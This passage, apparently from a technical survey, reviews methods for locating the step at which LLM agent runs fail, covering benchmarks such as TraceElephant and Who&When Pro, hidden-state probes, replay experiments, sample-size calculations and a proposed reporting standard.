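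Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, fills this gap. It has 220 failed runs from three systems: 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task; 91 from Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles; and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs code. Each record includes the full input to every step, the tool logs, the agents' configuration and the system's design. The labels follow the point-of-no-return definition, including its allowance for agents whose job is to catch other agents' mistakes.

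The best method that used only the records let an agent search them and open parts as needed, instead of reading everything in one prompt. It named the right component in 65.9% of the runs and the right step in 30.3%. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system, these scores fell to 54% and 17%. The 76% improvement in step accuracy that the paper attributes to full records is relative; the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs matter most.

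The 65.9% and 30.3% scores assume that the developer also knows the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, they drop to 59.1% and 26.1%. Letting the method re-run the system to check its candidates raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. These tests used models from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so the absolute scores are probably low by current standards, but newer models also can't read inputs that were never recorded.

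For agents that work from images, a text log leaves out even more. *Fine-MFA* (2026) collects 270 failed runs of agents that control a simulated robot or operate a computer through its screen. In 145 of them, finding the failure requires evidence from both the images and the text.

### Labels without annotators

Expert annotation is slow, and 184 or 220 runs are too few to train a model on. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces labels automatically in two ways.

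The first starts from a failed run and gives an "analyzer" model the log, the error messages and the correct solution to the task. Starting at the first step, the analyzer proposes a small correction to the agent's action. The correction should not reveal the solution. The system then continues from the corrected action. If it still fails, the analyzer moves to the next step. The label is the first step at which a correction leads to success.

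This procedure follows the earliest-correctable-error definition closely, but it uses only one re-run per step, so a lucky re-run can get a harmless step labelled as the error. In the coding run, the agent would have a 0.40 chance of success on each re-run even if the analyzer's corrections had no effect. The search would then stop at one of the two harmless first steps with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%, before it reached the wrong file. Labels from this procedure are therefore probably biased towards the start of the run.

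The second way starts from a successful run. The pipeline corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step and lets the system continue from there. If the run then fails, the pipeline labels the corrupted step as the failing step.

Together, the two procedures produced over 2,000 labelled failures from six multi-agent frameworks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used them to train the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and called the result AgenTracer-8B. The reward for each answer depends on whether it names the right step and the right agent.

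In 2025 the small model AgenTracer-8B beat much larger general models on Who&When, including Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18 percentage points. It found 37.3% of the failing steps in short logs and 20.7% in long ones. Every newer model that Zheng and colleagues tested does better with a plain prompt, although on a smaller set of logs. The weights of AgenTracer-8B are not public, so other groups can only quote its scores.

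Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took error planting much further in *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs on tasks from 26 benchmarks with text, images and video. They replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, plant an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at that step only, and let the agent continue. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), Liu and colleagues argue that pipelines like AgenTracer regenerate the whole run, so the part before the error can drift away from the original. Exact replay is meant to prevent this drift.

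Even with an exact replay, the planted error may not be the cause of the failure. Suppose an agent fails in 20% of its continuations from the chosen step without the error, and in 80% with it. Then up to a quarter of the failures after the planted error would have happened anyway.

*ReCast* tests current models on 1,251 text runs from Who&When Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna found 33.3% of the planted errors when it read the whole log at once and 63.6% when it read step by step. The first figure is close to the 25.7% expected from random guessing. Qwen3.5-27B scored below chance with the whole log, at 21.1%, but reached 60.3% step by step. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite order on TraceElephant, with 28.1% for the whole log and 16.7% step by step, and only 6.8% step by step on the coding runs. The two tests differ in models, logs and kind of failure, so they don't show which difference explains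 the reversal. One plausible reason is that a planted error looks wrong as soon as it appears, which suits a method that stops at the first suspicious step, whereas many natural mistakes look reasonable until later.

### Traces of the planting

Planted errors can also be detectable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that counts the words in one step at a time and never compares a step with the rest of the run. Who&When Pro includes two text-based systems that record the agent's reasoning. The classifier picked the planted error in all 311 runs of one, a text-game agent called ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of the other.

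ALFAgent's logs also reveal the planted error in a second way. The agent's steps after the error contain no reasoning, because of how the pipeline resumes the run. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores what the steps say.

Prompted models don't seem to use these cues. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56% to 59% of ALFAgent's errors. When Xu and Gao filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text, the accuracy of the two models they tested fell by at most 9 points. Rewording the planted error barely changed those two models' scores. But when the audit removed all reasoning from the logs, the scores of all three models fell by 42 to 46 points, so they were using the agent's written reasoning.

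The results were very different for two small models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on labeled ALFAgent runs. Both scored nearly 100%, but with the added reasoning, the smaller model's score fell by about 98 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, includes both planted errors and natural failures. The word-counting classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the gap may come from the kinds of task, since all the coding failures in the test were planted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks.

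These results are a reason for caution about high scores from trained attributors. ReCast trains a small network on the internal activity of a language model. When trained on other runs from Who&When Pro, it finds 91.4% of the planted errors in that benchmark. When trained on a separate collection of failures and tested on Who&When, it finds 45.4% of the errors in short logs and 33.3% in long ones. Nobody has shown that ReCast relies on the cues that Xu and Gao found, but its score on planted errors is weak evidence of how well it would do on a developer's own failed runs.

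### What the model's internal activity shows

A model might answer poorly because it hasn't identified the failing step, or because it has but its answer doesn't reflect that. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

As a model reads a log, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. Zheng and colleagues took the hidden state *x* at the last token of each step and trained a linear probe on it, a classifier of the form

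*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that failing steps in labelled logs score high and all other steps score low. It does not change the language model itself. On a new log, the predicted failing step is the one with the highest score.

The probes found more failing steps than the models named in their answers, a difference Zheng and colleagues call a "knows-but-won't-say gap". In short logs, Qwen 7B named at most 14.3% of the failing steps with any of three prompting methods, while a probe on its hidden states found 47.6%, close to the share GPT-5.6 Sol names in its answers. In long logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

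The evidence doesn't fully support the name, because the probe was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not. The probe could have learned where annotators tend to place mistakes, or which words go with them, as the word-counting classifier did on planted errors. A fairer test would compare the probe with a classifier trained only on the position and wording of each step. In *ReCast*, the hidden states of failing steps also look much like those of other steps when no classifier is trained to separate them. This is compatible with the probe's result, because a probe can detect a small but consistent difference between states that are similar overall.

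A second experiment gives stronger support. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zheng and colleagues looked for "locator" heads, which attend mostly to the failing step when the model is about to answer, and "writer" heads, which push the output towards whichever step number the model gives. Their method, called grafting, picks a step by a vote among the locator heads, then adds a signal to the writer heads that makes that step's number more likely. It needs labelled logs to find the locator heads, but no label for the log being examined.

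With grafting, the smallest Qwen model identified the failing step in 38.1% of short logs, up from 23.8% with its best prompt, and Qwen 7B did so in 30.2%, up from 14.3%. On long logs, Qwen 7B improved only from 7.1% to 10.7%. Small models therefore contain some usable information about the failing step that their answers don't reflect. The study did not examine the internals of GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, where this gap may be smaller or absent.

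### Near misses and log length

Exact-step accuracy scores an answer one step off the same as one twenty steps off. Near misses were common in *DeFA* (2026), where three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) read whole logs from Who&When. They named the labelled step in 15% to 18% of the runs, came within one step of it in 46% to 47%, and came within three steps in 61% to 73%.

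The labelled step received about 15% to 18% of the answers, and its two neighbours together received 29% to 32%, or roughly 15% each. Steps two or three away received about 4% to 7% each. The models often found the right part of the log, but among the labelled step and its two neighbours, they picked the labelled one hardly more often than chance. Neighbouring steps may belong to the same mistake. For example, an agent may form a wrong plan, write it down and act on it in three separate steps, but annotators have to label only one of them.

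Accepting answers within a few steps of the error can reward guessing in short logs. In a nine-step log, always answering "step 5" is within three steps of any error from step 2 to step 8, so it is right 78% of the time if every step is equally likely to be the error. Exact accuracy also depends on log length. A random guess is right 11% of the time in a nine-step log and 0.6% of the time in a 167-step log, the median length of the computer-use runs in *Fine-MFA*.

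Errors aren't spread evenly across the steps of a log. On the video runs in Who&When Pro, always guessing the final step is right 63.3% of the time, while GPT-4.1 is right 59.8% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main distortion in such scores and reports accuracy as the gain over a guess based on position alone. Measured against random guessing, GPT-5.6 Luna does better on the long logs of Who&When, where its 18.4% is a gain of 13 points, than on Who&When Pro, where its 33.3% is a gain of 8.

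Agent accuracy needs a similar check when more than one agent can be at fault. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to identify every faulty agent. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct sets, blaming every agent scores 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. If only a completely correct set counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

### Do people agree on the failing step?

All these scores depend on the label being correct. In TraceElephant, annotators worked independently in the first round, and Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then settled the uncertain cases together.

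*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* keeps the disagreements among its annotators. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 failed runs. Three experts, hired after interviews and trial annotations, independently marked every step as contributing to the failure or not, and wrote down what the agent should have done. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps.

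People agree more readily on whether a step is correct. *CatchBench* (2026) cites AgentProcessBench, whose annotators labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect and agreed 89.1% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with an alpha, because raw agreement is high whenever most steps get the same label. The annotators also had an easier task, since they didn't have to decide which of several errors made the run fail.

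Some failures have no failing step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. In the other 88, it marked the steps that contributed to the failure rather than one decisive error.

MP-Bench concludes that language models only seemed bad at this task because benchmarks accepted a single answer. It sampled several answers from each model and compared them with all three experts' annotations. The models recovered many of the experts' attributions and gave similar reasons. This is good evidence that exact-step accuracy understates how sensible the models' answers are, but weaker evidence that the models can find the cause, because several attempts at several acceptable targets are bound to produce more matches.

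Shen and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they compared labels with the measured chance of success at each step. They asked four models to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed and 10 successful coding runs. GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer in 21 of the 57 runs, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with both of them in 3. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed in 52, but they are so closely related that their agreement adds little evidence.

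The models also made errors that ambiguity can't explain. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. A successful run can contain a mistake, but a human annotator working from the same instructions reported one in only 1 of the 10. Claude Opus 5.5, reading pages prepared for human annotators, reported none. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 4 of the successful runs and o3 in 3, but GPT-5.5 gave the same answer three times in a row for only 6 of 20 runs, and o3 for only 5.

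More careful labels did not solve the problem either. The human and Opus 5.5 agreed on 15 of 30 failed runs, more than either did with any of the other models. Yet the agent's chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-named steps that Shen and colleagues tested, or at 9 of the 12 they tested from Opus 5.5. The four models named 95 different steps in total, and 64 of those showed no drop.

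Sampling noise explains some of this. Each chance of success was estimated from at least 16 continuations. With 16, a true drop from 0.40 to 0.30 would show up as no drop about a third of the time. The models also had to find the first mistake, which may not be the step where the run was lost. In 188 answers on failed runs, the four models picked the step with the largest measured drop in the chance of success only 7 times.

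Both explanations hold. Labels are ambiguous enough that a perfect score on exact steps would be suspicious, and models still miss things that careful readers get right. Neither people nor models can reliably tell from a log which step lowered the agent's chances of success. Some newer benchmarks, such as *ReplayRCA* (2026), therefore score an answer by the outcome of a replay instead of by a human label.

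### What developers can use

Developers can use a model's attribution to decide where to start reading a log. In roughly two-thirds of the Who&When logs, the labelled mistake is within three steps of the model's answer. A ranked list is more useful to developers than a single answer. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, ReCast ranks the labelled step first in 35.7% of cases and in the top five in 78.0%.

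Developers can improve the odds of finding the failing step by recording each step's full input and by giving the model the correct answer to the task if they have it. Asking several unrelated models, or one model several times, also helps. MP-Bench ranks steps by the share of annotators who marked them, so that developers can start with the steps every annotator marked. Developers can rank steps the same way using models' answers. A step that only one model picks may still be worth fixing, but the choice is more likely to reflect that model's own version of how the task should have gone.

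Agents can also receive an explanation of the error as feedback. Feedback from AgenTracer-8B improved existing systems such as MetaGPT by 4.8% to 14.2%. It included both an explanation and a step number, so the gain doesn't show that the agents needed the exact step.

These labels are a poor basis for automatic restarts. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the coding agent at the step a model had named would lower the expected success rate by 0.03 to 0.08. Restarting at a point chosen from the measured chances of success raised it from 0.44 to 0.57.

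## Can re-running the agent show which step mattered?

A log can make a step look suspicious, but it takes an experiment to find out what happens when that step changes. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes in the same way between evidence that makes a cause plausible and controlled re-execution, which directly examines the effect of changing the suspected step. Re-execution from an earlier point in a run is called replay, and it has six stages:

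1. **Record.** During the original run, software saves everything that shaped it: the full text sent to the model, the model's responses, the tools' replies, the settings and the random seeds.
2. **Restore.** The experimenter puts the agent and its environment back into the situation just before the step.
3. **Intervene.** The experimenter changes one thing, such as the action.
4. **Continue.** The agent carries on by itself until it finishes or runs out of steps.
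5. **Score.** The task's usual verifier scores the new ending.
6. **Repeat.** The experimenter runs stages 2 to 5 many times, both with the change and without it.

*ReplayRCA* follows this procedure in a simulated online shop. To restore a run, its software re-executes every recorded action from the start and checks that each observation matches the recording byte for byte. A model that has read the log then proposes one replacement action, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is the success rate of these continuations minus the success rate of five placebo continuations, which start from the same point but keep the agent's original action.

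In one of the benchmark's failed runs, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries in 44 steps, but its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Most models proposed a better email at step 43. Seven of these emails led to success in all 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 for the placebo, a gain of 80 percentage points. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to success in 3 of 5 continuations, compared with 0 of 5 for the placebo, a gain of 60 points. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 for the placebo, so the change probably made the outcome worse.

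### What has to be restored

Zhang distinguishes three operations that could all be called replay. The simplest feeds the recorded text back into the model and lets it write the next response. The second is more exact and resumes the model's computation, including its cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens and the state of the sampler that picks each new token. Recomputing the cache from the text can give slightly different numbers, and Zhang cites evidence that this adds noise to credit estimates for single tokens. The third restores a checkpoint of the environment, including its files, databases and running processes.

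The coding agent edited a file before step 6. If the experimenter restores only the text of the history up to that step, the file on disk is still the original, and the agent's next test runs on code that doesn't match what it has read.

One common way to restore an environment is to repeat all the recorded actions, but this also repeats their side effects, such as emails and payments. Another is to load a saved snapshot, which may leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested snapshots on AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools can be set to fail at random. A fixed program continued the task instead of a language model, so any differences had to come from the environment. They used a hash of each snapshot, a short code computed from its contents, to confirm that the restored copies were identical.

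The copies still behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. Five copies of the same snapshot always behaved the same way. The snapshot did not record how many random numbers the original run had already used, so every copy started from the beginning of the same random sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all the differences disappeared.

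None of these differences changed the final grade, but the program retried every failed call until it worked. A language model might instead change its plan after a failed call, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how often that would happen.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps such as phone, email and music. With the declared random seed, 42 runs reproduced the recorded output, database changes and verdict. When the replay software reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 runs did.

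Most of the 26-run gap between the replay methods was harmless. In 25 runs, the first mismatch was text about the expiry of a login token, the code that keeps a user signed in. At least 24 of those runs still ended with the right database changes and verdict. If only database changes and verdicts count, the gap shrinks to 4 runs.

A replay can also pass every check and still be in the wrong state. One run with 20 logins matched the recording under both methods, but the logins produced 20 different tokens with the declared seed alone and the same token 20 times with the repeated resets. Liu and Lu then logged out the current token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. This worked after the replay with the declared seed alone but failed after the one with repeated resets, where the two tokens were the same. Any test of a later step that relied on those tokens could have given a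 different result depending on how the run was restored.

### Unrepeatable models and irreversible tools

Even in a perfectly restored environment, the model may act differently when it is re-run. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. Rounding inside the model depends on the order in which numbers are added, and the calculation can change with how many other requests the server is handling. Shah's system, Causal Agent Replay, is therefore designed to report how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed seed can replay a run exactly.

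Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of the 4 calls they could compare returned the same response as before. On a serving system they controlled, all 34 calls returned the same response. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

Exact replay is needed to find out what would have happened in one particular run with the same random outcomes. To estimate the agent's chance of success from a given state, the experimenter only needs to sample continuations with the right probabilities and average their results. Most definitions of a decisive step concern the chance of success, so re-running can work even if the model's outputs aren't repeatable, but the environment must be restored correctly.

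Tools with real side effects are harder to re-run, because an experiment on a support agent can't issue the same refund fifty times. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses mocked ones, which return prepared replies. But after an intervention the agent may make a call with no prepared reply, so a mock has to simulate the tool rather than play back a recording. Developers of live agents therefore need a working test copy of the systems their agents act on.

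### Five interventions

Causal Agent Replay treats a run as a causal model in which each action depends on the history before it. It offers five interventions, which would answer different questions about step 3 of the coding run, where the agent opened the wrong file:

| Intervention | At step 3 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Let the agent choose again | Would the agent usually have done better from here? |
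| Force an action | Open the other file | Would this action have helped? |
| Change an observation | Reverse the order of the two files in the search results | Did the tool's reply steer the agent wrong? |
| Edit the context | Remove a sentence from the history | Did that sentence affect the choice? |
| Swap the model | Let another model continue | Could a different agent still have succeeded? |

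*When Failures Propagate* (2026) uses a version of the third intervention on agents that answer questions through several rounds of search. It replaces a retrieved fact with a false one and resumes the agent at the next round. Resuming the agent shows whether it repeats the false fact or recovers from it, which editing the finished log alone would not show.

Shah bases attributions on redrawing the action, because this doesn't require guessing the correct one. The main difficulty is that every later action is redrawn too, so Shah blames the latest step with a detectable effect rather than the step with the largest effect.

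Subtracting the effects of neighbouring steps is more informative because it gives the drop in the chance of success at each step, which Shen and colleagues measure. Shah suggests giving the original and changed branches the same random numbers so that they differ only because of the intervention. This is hard with language models because once the two texts diverge, the same random number no longer selects a comparable word.

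### How many runs a test needs

Agents often recover without any help. When *ReplayRCA* restored failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, even though the benchmark had selected runs that failed reliably. The paper also cites a 6.90% rate for unguided reruns on another dataset. In *MASIF* (2026), replay without a repair rescued 42.1% of the failures in a team of agents solving mathematics problems, and repairing a suspected step brought no clear further benefit. But repairs helped substantially more than replay alone in four of the seven agent set-ups the paper tested. Recovery rates without repair vary too much for one study to use another's as its control.

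Chance also means that each comparison needs many continuations. Take step 6 of the coding run, where the agent accepted a narrow test as confirmation and its chance of success fell from 0.25 to 0.05. To estimate both chances, the experimenter runs *n* continuations from just before the step and *n* from just after it. The standard error of the difference, its typical sampling error, is

SE = √[ (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.95) / *n* ] = √(0.235 / *n*)

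A common planning rule, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp also use, requires the true difference to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Solving 0.20 = 2.8 × SE for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × 0.235 / 0.20² ≈ 46

So testing this one step takes about 92 continuations. With 16 in each group, the test would detect the drop less than 40% of the time. Smaller drops need far more continuations, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number required. The drop from 0.40 to 0.30 at step 3 needs about 353 per group, and the drop from 0.30 to 0.25 at step 5 needs about 1,250.

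Neighbouring steps can share a group, so searching all eight steps would take 46 continuations from each of eight starting points, or 368 in total. A 64-step run of 131,000 tokens, like the ones in Zhang's survey, would need 2,944. If the average continuation is half as long as the full run, examining one failure would take about 190 million tokens. Even then, testing 64 steps at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms if none of the steps mattered.

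An experimenter can avoid most of these re-runs by testing only the steps that a log reader suspects, but may then miss the right one. Another option is to average over many runs. *ReplayRCA* uses five continuations per group, which is enough to reliably detect only very large differences at a single step, of about 0.6 or more. Averaged over its 62 failed runs, the best model's gain is 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. The benchmark can therefore show that models often propose useful repairs, but it is weak evidence about any one proposal.

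### When two steps fail together

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a coding run fails only if the agent edits the wrong file and also skips the full test suite. When the agent gets to redo either step, it makes the same mistake again with probability *q*, and the two choices are independent. The chance of failure then depends on which recorded mistakes the experimenter keeps:

| Recorded mistakes kept | Chance of failure | With *q* = 0.3 |
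|---|---|---|
| Neither | *q*² | 0.09 |
| Wrong file only | *q* | 0.30 |
| Skipped tests only | *q* | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 | 1.00 |

If the experimenter redraws one step and keeps the mistake in the other, the chance of failure falls from 1 to *q*. Each step therefore gets a credit of 1 − *q*, or 0.70 when *q* = 0.30. These credits add up to 1.40, although redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91. If the experimenter instead tests each mistake while redrawing the other step, each credit is only *q* − *q*², or 0.21. As *q* approaches zero, each step's credit approaches 1 under the first test and 0 under the second.

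The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every order in which the mistakes could be added. In half of the orders, the wrong file comes first and raises the chance of failure from *q*² to *q*. In the other half it comes second and raises the chance from *q* to 1. Its share is therefore

φ = ½ [ (*q* − *q*²) + (1 − *q*) ] = ½ (1 − *q*²)

The skipped tests get the same share by the same calculation. With *q* = 0.3, each share is 0.455, and the two add up to the full 0.91. As *q* approaches zero, each share approaches one half.

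Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model in which the first two steps caused failure only together and the third did nothing. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and they added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. Measuring each step's effect by redrawing it and everything after it would overcount. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and has an effect of 0.91, while redrawing only the second has an effect of 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.61.

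This test shows that the estimator works when the causes are known and the steps are simple, but real runs are much harder. With 64 steps, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations of recorded and redrawn steps, so Shah samples random orders. Each sampled combination still needs many runs. A later recorded action may also make no sense once an earlier one is redrawn. For example, if the agent now opens a different file, the recorded edit may refer to lines that don't exist there.

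### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to test a language model's diagnoses from a log. It is designed for teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans the task and instructs the others. When a plan fails, the orchestrator writes a new one, so a single log can contain several attempts with separate mistakes. DoVer splits the log into these attempts and names a suspected step in each. It then rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that step and continues the run three times from the checkpoint just before it.

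The published Who&When logs were too incomplete to restore a run. Ma and colleagues therefore added checkpoints to two agent frameworks and collected new failures, which they say took considerable engineering effort. They counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two continuations but made little progress.

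| Tasks | Attempts tested | Continuations that succeeded | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

The remaining diagnoses were partially validated, because the agents made clear progress but did not solve the task.

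In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The revised instruction was to open the file, which the agent had already done in the original run, and the task failed again. In an inconclusive case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three tasks that had previously been inconclusive. For a developer, learning that an agent lacks a tool may be more useful than a step number.

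The success rates do not show how much the repairs helped, because there was no placebo. The 49% on mathematics tasks is less impressive given that *MASIF* rescued 42.1% without any repair on the same dataset and kind of agent team, although the models and failed runs were different. The validation rule, which requires at least two of three continuations to succeed, is also lenient. If an agent recovers by itself 28% of the time, it would pass by luck in about 19% of cases. Two simpler methods, which had the model criticise its final answer and try to correct it, rescued none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. This suggests that going back into the run matters, but not that DoVer went back to the right step.

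### CausalFlow and REFLECT

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps of a failed run one after another, without first guessing which one caused the failure. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the step least.

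It found a repair for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics, 41.2% on programming, 44.5% on medical browsing and 21.9% on difficult web research. For the browsing and research tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed instead of the agent being re-run, so at least 181 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions. The number could be 354, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the mathematics repairs were also predicted. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand for each of the two web benchmarks and estimated that 86% to 91% were genuine.

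The model that wrote the corrections was shown the right answer but told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate on web research by 21 percentage points. If that comparison used the same kind of sample as the main result of 21.9%, almost no repairs would have remained. On programming tasks, where the repairs were actually executed, hiding the answer did not lower the repair rate.

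Even there, finding the responsible step was a less effective way to repair the run than Self-Refine, which asks the model to criticise and rewrite its work. Self-Refine fixed 80.3% of its programming failures. CausalFlow did make smaller changes, which make it easier to see what the original run got wrong. But they don't prove that the changed step was responsible, because one of the three attempts at a step can succeed by luck, and CausalFlow has no placebo to account for this.

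*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the replay to revise the diagnosis. The method picks a suspected step and replays the run with a correction written for that diagnosis. If the result changes, it compares the failed and repaired runs before giving a final diagnosis. REFLECT located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same diagnosing model on all four benchmarks, with the largest gains on logs of structured tool calls.

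According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues included two controls that DoVer and CausalFlow lack: a placebo message and a correction at the wrong step. The main replays used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is better evidence than a success rate alone.

Replay is also possible when the exact error is unknown. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) selects a continuous stretch of steps that should contain the decisive error with a chosen probability. The agent then restarts at the first step of that stretch, with information about the failed attempt. This is useful for recovery, but a successful restart doesn't show which step in the stretch mattered.

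### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that explanations of why an agent failed should not rest on labels assigned to finished logs. A label can show that something often occurs in failed runs without showing that it caused the failures. They discuss a catalogue of failure types that reports that poor verification is also common in successful runs.

Their own example comes from a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of the unsafe actions they analysed, 84.9% followed attacks hidden in responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the high share alone does not show that the route is unusually dangerous. After adjustment for the kind of attack and the risky behaviour involved, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

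Under the proposed standard, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore an executable state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. An estimate from a method already validated against such experiments would also count. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change:

- **Healed history:** correct the errors in the text that the agent reads.
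- **Changed source:** keep the words identical but attribute them to someone else, such as a user instead of the agent.
- **Placebo history:** substitute neutral text of the same length.
- **Injected error:** add a mistake, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Changing the apparent source of a statement can have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues in which models explicitly corrected a false statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory rather than from their own reasoning. Correcting a mistake in the history needs more care, because if the mistake also damaged a file, correcting only the text leaves the agent with a history that doesn't match the disk.

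The standard also requires a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between the restored run and a reference run. The reference should be the original run or a separate re-execution of it, because copies of one faulty snapshot can agree perfectly. A claim about one exact continuation requires exact agreement under the same random events, but a claim about probabilities requires only that the restored and original agents behave alike on average, within a margin chosen in advance.

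DoVer, CausalFlow, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay all lack a measured certificate, so readers can't tell how accurate their replays were. Few studies restore an executable state and continue the same agent from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify summaries of 41 papers on agent failure, and one model found one paper that did this while the other found three. The count is rough because the papers came from the researchers' own reading list.

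The standard is still a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run the full experiment they designed around it. It would test 288 states three times under each condition, which they calculate could detect differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points. For a developer with a smaller budget, a placebo is more useful than a certificate. If both branches start from the same restored state, the difference between them fairly measures the effect of the change, even if that state differs slightly from the original. The developer needs the certificate to apply the result to the run that failed.

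## Can a trained model or a judge score every step?

Replay can measure how much a step changed the chance of success, but examining one 64-step run that way could take thousands of continuations. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of runs, so scoring their steps requires a method that uses less compute. Researchers either train a process reward model (PRM) to predict a score for each step or prompt an existing language model to judge the steps.

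### Step labels in mathematics

PRMs come from work on mathematical problem solving. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled each step of solutions written by a language model as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous). The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on such labels can rank finished solutions or reward individual steps when training a language model.

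*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the annotators with sampled continuations. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if any of the attempts reaches the right answer. Training with the resulting step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. Also using the PRM to choose among several answers raised these figures to 89.1% and 43.5%.

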